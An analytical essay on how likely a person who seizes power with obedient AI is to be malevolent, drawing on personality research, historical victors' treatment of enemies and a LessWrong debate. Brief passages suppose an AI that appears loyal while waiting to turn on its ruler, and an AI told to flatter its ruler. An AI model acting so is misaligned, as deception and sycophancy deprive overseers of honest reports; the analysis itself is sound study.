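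Three dictators are too few to show how common such people are among rulers. Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge possible hindsight bias, since historians and journalists may look for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. They name five leaders who rose within fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well: Juan Carlos I of Spain, Atatürk, Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Only Atatürk came to power through a revolutionary war. Juan Carlos was Franco's chosen successor, and Marcus Aurelius was an emperor's adopted son. We would expect this pattern if violent struggles favour ruthless people, but five hand-picked examples are weak evidence for it.

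Althaus and Baumann think it plausible that ideology has shaped history much more than leaders' personalities have. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm, so a leader's personality probably matters too.

### Why dark traits might help

People high in dark traits may be more likely to want power. Narcissists want admiration, and Machiavellians, who treat other people as tools, want wealth and status. *What is malevolence?*, a review of how to measure these traits, cites a study in which all four dark traits correlated with a stronger desire for power.

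People with malevolent traits may also be better at gaining power. Narcissists often make a good first impression, Machiavellians plan far ahead, and psychopaths can lie without feeling guilty. In a civil war or a purge, someone who won't betray or kill a rival is at a serious disadvantage.

Other features of the same traits make it harder to gain power. Impulsive psychopaths are more likely than other people to end up in prison, in a psychiatric hospital or homeless, and narcissists lose supporters who get to know them well. The most dangerous people are probably callous but self-controlled. Researchers know little about them, because many studies of psychopaths recruit prisoners, which leaves out people who were never caught.

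Power also often goes to people whom others trust, but this protects us only if we can tell who deserves trust. Even experienced politicians have badly misjudged this. Neville Chamberlain believed Hitler was sincere, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements.

### How many people have these traits?

*What is malevolence?* collects several estimates for the general population, which vary widely with the definition:

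| Measure | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, by a checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour | 1.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, if at least one symptom causes problems | 6.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, if every symptom counted causes problems | 1.0% |
| Average score of at least 4 out of 5 on a questionnaire about dark traits in general | about 3% |
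| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 16.7% |

Both figures for narcissism come from the same survey of 43,093 American adults. The first figure for psychopathy has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 7.9%. Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether one person in a hundred or one in twenty is malevolent, let alone how many of them gain power.

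Most of these measures also don't distinguish wanting others to suffer from not caring whether they do. *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being *or to fail to value it*. A psychopath who feels nothing for others meets this definition, but is more like an indifferent AI than like a torturer.

The last row does measure a wish for others to suffer. It comes from a 16-question survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. But respondents could take "some people" to mean an abusive parent or a war criminal, so many who agreed may have been thinking of someone they believed deserved to suffer. The item also doesn't measure how much suffering they wanted.

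### What selection does to a small share

Imagine 10,000 ambitious people, of whom 100, or 1%, are malicious. Suppose the others each have a 1% chance of reaching high office, so that 99 of them do. If malicious people are five times as likely to reach it, 5 of them do, and they make up 4.8% of the 104 people in office. If they are 20 times as likely, 20 of them do, and they make up 16.8% of the 119 people in office.

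This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the share of malicious people among those who succeed as

*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*),

where *p* is their share of the candidates and *k* is how many times as likely they are to succeed as anyone else. Different assumptions give very different answers:

| Malicious share of candidates | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
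| 1% | 1% | 4.8% | 16.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 20.8% | 51.3% |

A 10% chance of a horrible ruler, the top of Herd's range, requires a *k* of 11 if 1% of people are malicious and a *k* of 111 if only 0.1% are. Someone who thinks malicious people are very rare can therefore reach 10% only by assuming that the contest for power favours them enormously.

Small advantages multiply, so such a large *k* isn't absurd. A group that is twice as likely as others to seek power, and two and a half times as likely to get it after trying, has a *k* of 5. If malicious people are one and a half times as likely as others to win each promotion, *k* is about 5 after four promotions and 17 after seven. The effects of good screening also multiply. If malicious people were a third less likely than others to win each promotion, they would fall from 1% of the candidates to 0.2% of those who won four promotions.

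### Company leadership

The best systematic evidence about *k* comes from business. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, and a weak negative correlation with being an effective one. They concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite, despite headlines claiming that one chief executive in five is a psychopath.

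The link between psychopathy and becoming a leader appeared in men but hardly in women. In a summary for the psychologists' society SPSP, Landay and Harms write that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that companies are failing to screen such men out. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues found in another meta-analysis that narcissists are also more likely to become leaders, but are no more effective once they do.

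Even a weak correlation between psychopathy and success in gaining power could make dangerous people several times more common among the most powerful. Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues (2014), in *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, surveyed 3,387 people and found a correlation of 0.13 between psychopathy and the number of leadership positions someone had held. If we count the most psychopathic 1% of people as dangerous, and assume that psychopathy and success in gaining power both follow bell curves with this correlation, dangerous people would make up 1.7% of the most successful tenth of the population but 4.5% of the most successful one in a million. The 4.5% figure is close to the result for a *k* of 5.

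The correlation with leadership depends on the type of psychopathy, however. It was 0.15 for fearless dominance, or boldness, and only 0.05 for coldheartedness. At 0.05, the most coldhearted 1% would make up just 1.9% of the one-in-a-million group. So boldness seems to help people become leaders much more than callousness does, and bold people don't necessarily wish anyone harm.

These calculations extrapolate a long way, from people who have run a team or a club to people who might run the world. Landay and colleagues also found that the relationship curves slightly. Leaders may be most effective with a moderate amount of psychopathy, in which case extreme psychopaths would do worse than a straight line predicts.

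Another meta-analysis, cited in *What is malevolence?*, suggests stronger selection. It found psychopathy in 12.9% of people in certain professional groups, including managers and executives, compared with 4.5% of adults overall, which corresponds to a *k* of about 3. But these groups included people who were not leaders, and their higher rate could reflect who enters those professions rather than who gets promoted within them.

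### Elections

Voters may reward some dark traits. Nai (2019) used expert ratings of 122 candidates in 55 national elections and found that the more successful candidates tended to be high in conscientiousness, openness to experience and psychopathy.

Candidates for election may also differ from the public before anyone votes. In a German study cited in *What is malevolence?*, candidates for state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a 5-point scale of dark traits in general. The difference is substantial, but students are a poor comparison group, and the candidates answered only six questions about themselves.

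The most relevant comparison is between autocrats and other politicians. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, compared 157 politicians who stood in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. They identified 14 as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Viktor Orbán. More than 1,800 scholars of politics rated the candidates' personalities, and the 14 scored significantly higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, even compared with other right-wing politicians. ASCoR (2020), Nai's research school in Amsterdam, reports that Putin differed slightly from the rest of the 14, scoring relatively high for strategic planning.

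The results fit the idea that people high in dark traits are drawn to unchecked power. But Nai and Toros selected the 14 politicians because political observers and the media often describe them as autocrats, and the scholars who rated them knew their reputations. Someone who considers a politician a threat to democracy may well rate him as callous for that reason. The ratings also left out sadism, which of the four dark traits is the most relevant to deliberately causing suffering.

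### Judging a personality from a distance

Most of the scholars in the strongmen study had never examined the candidates they rated. Each candidate received an average of 6.3 ratings, and about 80% of the experts whom Nai and Toros contacted didn't reply. Those who replied leaned slightly to the left, which could have biased their ratings of right-wing politicians. They also gave their ratings after the election, when they knew who had won. If the experts in Nai's study of election results did the same, some candidates may have seemed ruthless to them because they had won.

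Studies of dark traits in politicians rarely involve the politicians themselves, which is a weakness of the whole field. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates…* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) found 40 such studies published since 2002. Outsiders rated the politicians in 80% of them, and only 17.5% involved politicians directly. Half focused on the United States, and most of the research was about Western democracies, so we can learn least from it about dictatorships, where personality may matter most.

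The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for its members to comment on people's mental health without examining them and getting their consent. It adopted this rule after *Fact* magazine published psychiatrists' opinions of the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater in 1964. One psychiatrist detected "megalomaniacal, grandiose omnipotence" in him. Explaining atrocities by a leader's cruelty is also often circular, because we usually infer the cruelty from those same atrocities.

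Giving the leaders themselves a questionnaire would hardly be better, since anyone clever enough to take over a country can fake kind answers. Althaus and Baumann want tests that people can't cheat, perhaps based on brain scans or interviews with former colleagues. No such test exists, according to *What is malevolence?*. Even a good test would be dangerous if a government used it to label its opponents psychopaths.

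### Inheritance and coups

If power is inherited and birth alone decides who rules, then *k* is 1, and monarchs should be about as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Althaus and Baumann suggest that this could be better than fierce competition, which the most ruthless people tend to win. The same would be true of choosing rulers by lottery. But dark traits are partly genetic, so the descendants of a brutal conqueror may be worse than average, and inheritance provides no way to remove a bad heir. Kim Jong-il inherited North Korea from his father, and Althaus and Baumann count both men as malevolent.

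Coups and revolutions probably select most strongly for malice, because everyone who refuses to break the law or use violence drops out. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* says that many of the ways power becomes concentrated select for bad people. A human takeover would most resemble a coup, so the value of *k* for this route matters most to the argument. Nobody has measured it, and it has the least evidence behind it.

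Someone who used AI to seize a country would probably already hold a senior position in a company, army or government, and so would have passed through two stages of selection. If malicious people were three times as likely to reach such a position and, once there, five times as likely to use it to seize power, *k* would be 15. If they were 1% of the population, they would be 13% of those who seized power.

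Selection for malicious motives would be weaker if decent people also seized power. They might do so if they believed a worse person or a misaligned AI would otherwise seize it. But malicious people could also use this belief to justify seizing power, and outsiders would find it hard to tell who held it sincerely.

### People who aren't sadists

Even if Herd is right that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards others in general, that figure leaves out people who would never hurt a stranger for fun but want certain people to suffer. Herd defines a basically good person by the sum of their good and ill will, so a ruler who wished eight billion people well but wanted a thousand traitors to spend their lives in agony would easily meet the definition.

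People like this are much more common than sadists. In a large German survey in 2021, about 12% of respondents said they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong. In the six-country survey about creating a hell, between 7% and 25% met the combined measure, depending on the country and the statement.

These motives are common enough that many powerful people could have them even if the motives don't help anyone gain power. Suppose that the 10,000 ambitious people in the earlier example include 100 sadists and another 1,000 people who would punish their enemies severely if nobody could stop them. If 5% of the sadists and 1% of everyone else reach high office, that makes 5 sadists, 10 punishers and 89 others. The punishers outnumber the sadists two to one, although they had no advantage in reaching office.

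A typical punisher is less dangerous than a typical sadist, since most people who take revenge would be satisfied with far less than torture. The people who wanted a hell wanted much worse, but they were only answering a survey, so the share who would actually create one could be much lower than 7%.

Sadists and fanatics also overlap, so we can't simply add their numbers together. Someone who is both enjoys cruelty and has a reason to think it right. Althaus and Baumann cite several studies in which people high in dark traits were more likely to hold extreme political views and to support political violence. Cruel people can also have sincere moral convictions. Stalin repeatedly risked his life and went to prison for communism before he had any power, and Hitler, a vegetarian, described the slaughter of animals at dinner to put his colleagues off meat.

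Even a perfect test for sadism would miss many people who might use power to cause suffering. A committee choosing who would control a powerful AI could reject everyone who had ever enjoyed hurting someone, and still approve an honest, conscientious judge who believed that a mass murderer should suffer separately for every victim.

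## How victors have treated defeated enemies

Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so nobody knows how a person with that much power would treat defeated enemies. The closest evidence comes from people who won a civil war or conquered a country outright, because for a while they could do more or less what they liked to the losers.

Killing during a war reveals little about what the killer wants for its own sake, because each dead enemy is one fewer to fight. How victors treat enemies who can no longer fight is more informative. If the harm stops, the victor probably only wanted to win, but if it continues or grows, its form gives some idea of the aim. A victor who wants enemies dead can have them shot, and one who wants submission can spare those who give in. Only a victor who wants suffering has a reason to keep enemies alive in misery, or to kill them slowly, when a quick death or a surrender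 would do.

This test can mislead, because a slow public execution also frightens the crowd. Cruelty towards people who had already submitted, or who were never a threat, is better evidence that the victors wanted people to suffer.

### Sulla's lists

In November 82 BCE the Roman general Sulla defeated the supporters of his dead rival Marius outside the gates of Rome. According to the biographer Plutarch, Sulla's soldiers then slaughtered several thousand prisoners so close to the Senate that its members could hear the screams. As the killings continued, a senator asked Sulla to at least tell people whom he meant to spare. Sulla responded by posting proscriptions, lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward. The state took the victims' property and barred their sons and grandsons from office.

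Plutarch describes three lists with 520 names in all, a total that the French historian François Hinard thought about right. Other ancient writers give much higher numbers, up to 4,700.

Plunder was clearly the motive for some of the killings. Sulla had tens of thousands of veterans to reward with land, and his friends wanted estates. Plutarch tells of a man with no interest in politics who found his own name on a list and said that his country house had condemned him. In a court speech in 80 BCE, Cicero described how a landowner's enemies added the man's name after he was dead and the lists had closed. One of Sulla's freedmen then bought the estate, worth six million sesterces, for two thousand.

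Sulla also had reason to be afraid. Marius's supporters still held Sicily and North Africa, and one of them later fought on in Spain for years. Barring the sons of the dead from office made it harder for them to take revenge.

But Sulla also had Marius's remains dug up and scattered, which made nobody safer or richer. The most notorious torture victim was Marius's nephew Gratidianus, who had driven a senator named Catulus to suicide. Sulla's men broke his limbs and gouged out his eyes at the Catulus family's tomb, apparently to please Catulus's son. A victor may reward followers by letting them settle their own grudges.

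For most people on Sulla's proscription lists, the aim was to kill them and confiscate their property. A bounty hunter gained nothing by prolonging the killing. Sulla set a closing date of 1 June 81 BCE, and later gave up his office and retired, which suggests that his desire for revenge was limited. But the ban on his victims' descendants holding public office lasted for almost thirty years after his death.

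### The Yongle emperor and the officials who refused

In 1402 the Chinese prince Zhu Di captured Nanjing after a three-year war against his nephew, the Jianwen emperor, and took the throne as the Yongle emperor. Many of the nephew's officials submitted and kept their careers, and several became the new emperor's closest advisers. Yongle had others executed along with their relatives, and banished or enslaved many more. Historians generally think the purge affected tens of thousands of people, although the records are poor.

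The best-known victim is the scholar Fang Xiaoru. In the traditional story, the Yongle emperor asked him to write the proclamation announcing the new reign, and Fang refused. When the emperor threatened to kill Fang's family to the ninth degree of kinship, Fang answered that the tenth would make no difference. The emperor had Fang cut to pieces and 873 others killed, including students and friends, whom he counted as the tenth degree. Historians doubt the number and the dialogue. Yongle's court rewrote the official record of the war, and many of the surviving details come from much later authors who admired the loyalists.

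If the outline is right, the emperor mainly wanted submission. He wanted Fang's signature because Fang was widely respected, and he made the punishment harsher when Fang refused. He had seized the throne from his nephew, the lawful emperor, whose body nobody could identify with certainty after a palace fire. Terror could discourage people from claiming that the nephew was still alive, and killing whole families left fewer people to avenge the dead.

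Security explains only part of how the survivors were treated. The emperor sent wives and daughters of executed officials to the state entertainment bureau, where they were in effect forced into prostitution. These women posed little military threat. Their punishment may have warned other officials to stay loyal, but it continued for years after the purge had made that warning clear. The emperor's son freed the surviving relatives in 1424, within months of his father's death.

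Yongle also locked up his nephew's two-year-old son, a possible rival for the throne. A later emperor released him in 1457, when he was in his fifties and reportedly couldn't recognise common farm animals. This is an extreme example of an instrumental motive, since nobody needed him to suffer but keeping him locked up was safer than releasing him.

### Spain after April 1939

General Francisco Franco declared victory in the Spanish Civil War on 1 April 1939. The Republic no longer had an army, and hundreds of thousands of its supporters had fled to France. The historian Paul Preston estimates that the regime executed about 20,000 people after the war. Julián Casanova estimates that it executed at least 50,000 in the following decade. Both think Franco's side killed more people behind the lines during the war than afterwards, so the killing slowed after victory but continued for years.

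Franco's government counted about 270,000 people in its prisons at the start of 1940, roughly one Spaniard in a hundred. Thousands died of hunger and disease. Military courts convicted many of the prisoners of "aiding rebellion" because they had stayed loyal to the government that Franco rebelled against.

Deterrence was an important aim, since Franco wanted to make sure the left could never challenge him again. The regime also profited. A law of February 1939 allowed it to fine people and seize their property for political activity as far back as October 1934, and prisoners worked on railways, dams and a vast monument to the war. But the regime lost workers when it executed or starved prisoners, so profit can't have been the main reason for the deaths.

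Revenge and moral conviction mattered a great deal in Franco's repression. People in the Republican zone had killed around 50,000 civilians during the Spanish Civil War, including nearly 7,000 priests, monks and nuns, and bereaved neighbours and relatives made many of the accusations afterwards. The regime described prison labour as a way for prisoners to atone for their guilt. Guards made prisoners sing patriotic songs, and chaplains urged the condemned to repent before they were shot. In many towns, Franco's supporters shaved Republican women's heads, forced them to drink castor oil, a strong laxative, and paraded them through the streets.

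The timing also suggests that fear was not the only motive. Executions were most frequent soon after the civil war, when the opposition was weakest. They had fallen sharply by October 1944, when several thousand exiled fighters invaded from France. But Franco had other reasons to ease the repression, since the prisons were too full and too expensive, and Germany, which had helped him win, was losing the Second World War. By 1945 the number of prisoners had fallen to between 50,000 and 60,000. Franco ruled for another thirty years without trying to punish the losers on the same scale.

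Of the three victors, Franco is the closest example of how a ruler who sincerely wants retribution acts after winning. He punished huge numbers of people who could no longer fight, and often humiliated them. But the punishment became less severe over time, as we would expect if it was partly a response to specific wrongs.

### Victors who held back

After Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BCE, a group of oligarchs known as the Thirty seized power in the city and killed about 1,500 people in less than a year. Exiled democrats fought their way back in 403. They then swore "not to remember past wrongs", which in practice meant not prosecuting people for what they had done under the oligarchs. The amnesty excluded the Thirty and a few of their officials, but even these men could return if they underwent a public examination of their conduct. When someone tried to pursue an old grievance, the Council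 had him executed without trial as a warning to others.

However, the democrats were under pressure from Sparta. A Spartan king had arrived with an army, beaten them in a skirmish and helped to arrange the peace. Two years later, when Sparta was less involved, the democrats invited the generals of the remaining oligarchs to a meeting and killed them. But they then made peace with the generals' followers, and the historian Xenophon, who was critical of democracy, wrote that they kept their oath. So the threat from Sparta may explain why the democrats accepted the amnesty, but not why they mostly respected it later.

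When the Confederacy surrendered in 1865, the United States was in a strong position to punish its leaders. About 360,000 Union soldiers had died, and a Confederate sympathizer had just assassinated Abraham Lincoln. His successor, Andrew Johnson, had often said that treason must be made odious. Yet the government never executed a Confederate political leader. Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, spent two years in prison, and prosecutors dropped his treason case after Johnson issued a general amnesty in December 1868. The most prominent person the government hanged for wartime conduct was Henry Wirz, who ran the prison camp at Andersonville, where about 13,000 Union prisoners died.

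Promises and law protected the Confederate leaders more than forgiveness did. Ulysses Grant had told Robert E. Lee's soldiers that they could go home undisturbed if they kept the peace, and when a grand jury indicted Lee for treason, Grant threatened to resign unless the government honoured those terms. Jefferson Davis had a right to a jury trial in Virginia, and prosecutors feared that a local jury would acquit him, which might have implied that secession was legal. A ruler above the law could have ignored both Grant's promise and Davis's right to a jury.

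Leniency towards Confederate leaders also harmed Black Southerners. Johnson gave former Confederates back land that the army had given to freed slaves, and Southern legislatures passed laws to keep Black workers under control. In 1866 white mobs killed dozens of Black people in Memphis and dozens more in New Orleans. Judging a victor only by how the defeated leaders fared would miss these harms.

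### The choice in 1945

The Allies seriously considered treating Germany more harshly than they did. At the Tehran conference in 1943, Stalin suggested shooting 50,000 German officers, perhaps as a joke, and Winston Churchill walked out. But Churchill wanted to execute the main Nazi leaders without trial, and Britain held that position until the last weeks of the war.

In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the American treasury secretary, proposed breaking up Germany and removing its heavy industry so that it could never start another war. He also wanted soldiers to identify the worst war criminals and shoot them. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill briefly approved a version that would have made Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral". Roosevelt wanted ordinary Germans to learn that they had lost. A few weeks earlier he had written that if they ran out of food, the army could give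 them soup three times a day. That would keep them healthy, he wrote, and they would remember it all their lives.

Roosevelt's secretary of war, Henry Stimson, argued that impoverishing a whole nation would be a crime like those the Germans had committed, and would damage the European economy. The plan leaked to the newspapers shortly before a presidential election, and Roosevelt backed away from it, though parts of it influenced the first years of the occupation. In 1947 the former president Herbert Hoover reported that Germany could become a farming country only if 25 million people died or left. By then the Western powers wanted German coal and steel for Europe's recovery and West Germans as allies against the Soviet Union.

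Stimson also wanted trials, as did the Soviet Union, though it expected the judges to convict everyone. At Nuremberg the judges sentenced twelve of the leading Nazis to death, imprisoned seven and acquitted three. The condemned men were responsible for some of the worst crimes in history, but nobody in authority proposed torturing them. Even the harshest official proposals called for quick executions or aimed to prevent another war.

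Germans in the east fared much worse. Red Army soldiers raped women on an enormous scale, and governments in eastern Europe expelled about twelve million Germans, at least several hundred thousand of whom died. The restraint Stimson argued for depended on elections, a free press and courts, as well as his own principles.

### Killing after civil wars

Licklider (1995), in *The Consequences of Negotiated Settlements in Civil Wars, 1945–1993*, compared 91 civil wars to test the idea that peace lasts longer after a victory than after a settlement, because a victor destroys the losers' organisation while a settlement leaves both sides able to fight again. He found longer peace after victories only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious wars. In those wars, victories were also more likely than settlements to be followed by genocide.

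Toft notes in *Peace through Security* that Licklider tested the durability of peace with a simple cross-tabulation. Such a comparison can't show that victory causes the outcomes associated with it. Governments willing to massacre a minority may also be less willing to negotiate with it, in which case victory and genocide would occur together even if neither caused the other.

Uzonyi (2015), in *Civil War Victory and the Onset of Genocide and Politicide*, examined every period after a civil war between 1955 and 2009. He found that mass killing was more likely to begin after a clear victory than after a settlement or an inconclusive end. He argues that this is because victors can hunt down dissidents throughout the country without fearing armed resistance. Victors were also more likely to commit politicide, the mass killing of people for their political opposition, than genocide, which targets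 a communal group. This makes sense if victors want to remove political enemies from every part of the population.

This finding is the most direct evidence that rulers become more dangerous when their enemies can't fight back, but it concerns the opportunity to kill more than the wish to cause suffering. A victor may kill dissidents because they could organise another rebellion in ten years. Political enemies are also the people a vengeful ruler would most want to punish, so the preference for politicide fits either motive. The finding also compares victories with other endings, so mass killing could be several times as likely after a victory and still follow only a minority of victories.

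How much did victors have to fear from the losers? Toft, in *Ending Civil Wars*, counted how many wars between 1940 and 2000 started again:

| How the war ended | Wars | Wars that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Government victory | 48 | 8 (17%) |
| Rebel victory | 33 | 2 (6%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 (22%) |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 (31%) |

Altogether, war returned after 12% of victories. After adjusting for how deadly the war was and whether it was fought over identity or territory, Toft estimated that victory made a new war 24 percentage points less likely than other endings did. But the raw counts are small, and if two of the five failed settlements had held, settlements would have failed about as rarely as victories.

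Victors therefore had less to fear than people who had settled, but governments that had just survived a rebellion still faced about a one-in-six chance of another war. Toft writes that these governments tended to treat surviving rebels extremely harshly, with exile or prison at best and torture or murder at worst. Rebels who won seem to have governed more mildly. According to a summary of Toft's results on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, autocracy decreased after rebel victories, while repression remained when governments won. The decrease is a little surprising if violent struggles for power favour ruthless people, but it may reflect how repressive the old governments were.

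Marginal Revolution's *A Time to Kill, A Time to Heal* (2018) quotes a study by Uzonyi and Hanania of all civil wars between 1946 and 2006. When governments began mass killing after a war, fighting returned sooner, because the killing created new grievances without weakening an opposition that could still fight. If victors killed only to prevent another war, we would expect the opposite, at least on average. Governments that carried out mass killings during a war had longer peace afterwards, apparently because they left fewer people able to fight. The results held after the researchers accounted for when governments are more likely to resort to mass killing.

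So killing after a war seems to have been a bad way to become safer. The motive may have been revenge or hatred, but this doesn't prove either. Rulers didn't have these statistics, and a frightened ruler can sincerely believe that one more purge will end the danger. A government might also have secret evidence of a coming revolt that no dataset records.

Like the death tolls of fanatical regimes, these studies measure killing rather than suffering. They would leave out a victor who kept 5,000 people alive in agony.

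### What would be different about a world ruler

Past victors had reasons to be cruel that a secure ruler of the world might lack. Sulla needed land for his soldiers, and Yongle worried that his nephew might reappear. Victors also risked being killed by enemies they had spared. Julius Caesar pardoned many of the Romans who had fought against him, and some of them joined in his murder in 44 BCE. When his successors issued their own proscriptions the next year, they cited his murder as a reason not to show mercy. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow could be as forgiving as Caesar without that risk. If fear and greed caused most past cruelty, such a ruler is likely to be less cruel than past victors were.

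History may also overstate how cruel future victors would be, because followers often demand revenge. Sulla's supporters wanted their enemies dead, and Franco's courts relied on denunciations from the public. Someone who ruled through machines wouldn't have to reward supporters by punishing their enemies.

The choice of famous cases exaggerates cruelty as well. Suppose 15 out of 100 victors massacre their enemies, and that historians write at length about 80% of the massacres but only 20% of the quieter victories. Readers will then know of 12 massacres and 17 quieter victories, so 41% of the victors they have heard of will be killers, almost three times the true share. Hostile writers may add to the effect by inventing atrocities. (Some massacres have left no record at all, which works the other way, and the Athenian amnesty is famous because it was unusually merciful.)

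Other differences make history too hopeful a guide to AI futures. Victors usually needed the losers, or somebody who cared about the losers. The Western Allies wanted a productive Germany, Franco couldn't keep a hundredth of his people in prison indefinitely, and even Yongle needed experienced officials to run his empire. Sparta could have punished the Athenian democrats if they had broken the peace. A ruler who didn't need workers, officials or allies would have fewer reasons to stop punishing enemies, and nobody else would have the power to intervene.

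Death also cut punishments short. The relatives of the officials whom the Yongle Emperor executed had to wait only until his death for a kinder emperor. Franco's prisons emptied while he was still in power, so a long reign doesn't always mean endless punishment. But these rulers all died within decades, so we can't tell from history how long the most vengeful would have kept punishing their enemies.

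These biases affect different kinds of ruler, so they don't simply cancel out. Frightened or greedy victors would probably be less dangerous than history suggests if they had complete security and abundance. But the historical record probably understates the danger from the rare victor who wanted suffering for its own sake, because such a person always ran out of money, helpers, victims or time. Most of the victors described here eventually stopped or softened. A few would not have, and there is little historical evidence of what they would do without those limits.

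## Whether secure rule removes the reasons for repression

If past dictators were cruel mostly out of fear, a ruler with obedient AI and no rivals might be fairly gentle, and the case for worrying about human rule would be much weaker.

### The dictator's dilemma

Dictators can force people to show support, but they can't force them to feel it or easily tell who does. The economist Wintrobe (2001) starts his account of autocracy from this insecurity, which he calls the dictator's dilemma. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012) gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was most proud of his lyre playing and often entered musical contests. The judges had every reason to give him the prize, whatever they thought of his music.

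Repression makes it harder for a ruler to tell who is disloyal. Suppose 10 of a ruler's 100 generals are plotting. Under a mild regime, 90% of the loyal generals praise the ruler in public, but only 30% of the plotters do. Seven of the 16 generals who stay silent are therefore plotters, so the ruler has reason to investigate the silent ones first. Under a brutal regime, silence is dangerous and all 100 generals praise the ruler. Each then has the same 10% chance of being a plotter, and the ruler would have to arrest all of them to be sure of catching every plotter.

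Repression also protects rulers by making it harder to organise against them. But when a regime is so repressive that neither the ruler nor the opposition knows how popular the ruler is, the ruler must either send in the police when there may be no threat or hold back when there may be a real one. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) studies this dilemma with a formal model.

A ruler who holds back from repression can be killed. On 21 December 1989, a crowd that Nicolae Ceaușescu had summoned to cheer him in Bucharest began to boo. Four days later, Romanian soldiers shot him and his wife. Most dictators who fall lose power to insiders, so the people closest to them are the most dangerous. A ruler in that position has a strong reason to torture a suspect on thin evidence, even without personal ill will.

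### What loyal AI would change

With loyal AI and no rivals, most of these reasons would disappear:

| Why an insecure ruler represses people | What would change |
|---|---|
| The ruler can't tell who is plotting. | AI could watch everyone, so nobody would need to extract confessions. |
| A coup or revolt could succeed. | Machines would guard the ruler, and no general or crowd could defeat them. |
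| Harsh examples frighten others into obeying. | Disobedience would no longer be a threat. |
| Supporters demand rewards or revenge. | The ruler would not need supporters. |
| Officials hide their failures, and the ruler suspects sabotage. | AI could explain why the harvest failed. |

But rulers must also believe they are safe. A loyal AI may look exactly like a treacherous one that is waiting for its chance, so the dilemma could return with the AI in place of the generals. A ruler who doubted the AI might turn on the engineers who knew how to alter it. If a small group took over, each member would still have reason to fear the others. And someone who has just seized power isn't secure yet, so a new ruler could have the AI's powers while still fearing overthrow.

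### Seth Herd and cousin_it

In 2026 Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it published a debate on LessWrong about what one or a few people would do with obedient AI. They had exchanged drafts in private for about ten rounds, revising them in response to each other, and still disagreed at the end.

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd thinks that competition for power makes people worse, and that we blame power itself because nobody has ever held it securely. Many of the worst monarchs risked death and torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. A ruler with no rivals and an honest, superintelligent adviser would be safer than anyone has ever been. Herd argues that most people behave better when they feel safe, and become better over time, so secure power "purifies".

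On this view, greed, fear and ignorance caused most of the suffering under dictators. Russian nobles exploited their serfs for money, and some of the worst abuses seem to have happened when a noble faced financial ruin. (Herd learned about serfdom only by asking two AI models.) The party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. He slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later production, and then killed himself in disgrace. Herd accepts that a ruler might want revenge at first, but doubts that people can hold grudges for centuries, and thinks most would rather spend eternity as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

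cousin_it replies that rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. It would not help that a ruler with AI had no need of anyone's labour, because the early United States had no need of the Native Americans either. A ruler with land to spare might give it to newly created favourites instead of to us. Even a well-meaning ruler could force a religion or an ideology on everybody, for example by putting gay people through conversion therapy.

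He also doubts that a wise AI would restrain the ruler, because rulers want yes-men. He points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. With an AI that always agreed, a ruler could drift into a private world in which other people seemed less important or less real. Herd answers that a ruler would probably have to ask a superintelligence for flattery, and would remember having asked. That seems too hopeful to me, because people who surround themselves with flatterers rarely think of it as asking for flattery. Herd also admits in a footnote that rulers may well tell their AI to be sycophantic.

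The two also disagree about the alternative of giving powerful AI to many people. Herd expects that somebody would use it to build a terrible weapon or seize control, while cousin_it expects defences to keep up. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed human values instead of one person's orders.

One reader objected to Herd that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might control culture to protect their own reputation. Herd agreed that this motive was real, but thought it much weaker than the fear of seeing your family tortured, and thought the easiest way to win people's good opinion would be to give them what they want.

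Another reader doubted that comfort improves anyone. We would not expect a three-year-old to grow into the best version of themselves if the AI gave them whatever they asked for and they never met a difficulty they hadn't asked for. Herd replied that the ruler's values don't have to improve, because a ruler who wishes people even slightly more good than harm would make most lives better. That may be true, but it would not protect the few people the ruler hates.

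A third joked that a world created by good people would have no torture, only "incentives" for bad people to fix themselves. The joke has a serious point, since a ruler who wants to be a hero can still punish people horribly if the ruler thinks heroes do that.

### Leopold's two countries

Leopold's case is useful because the same man ruled both Belgium and the Congo Free State. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who needed ministers and a parliament to govern. He controlled the Congo Free State personally from 1885 to 1908. His agents there took hostages and burned villages to make people collect rubber. Soldiers cut off hands, partly to prove to their officers that they had not wasted cartridges. Historians disagree about how many people died, with some estimates as high as ten million.

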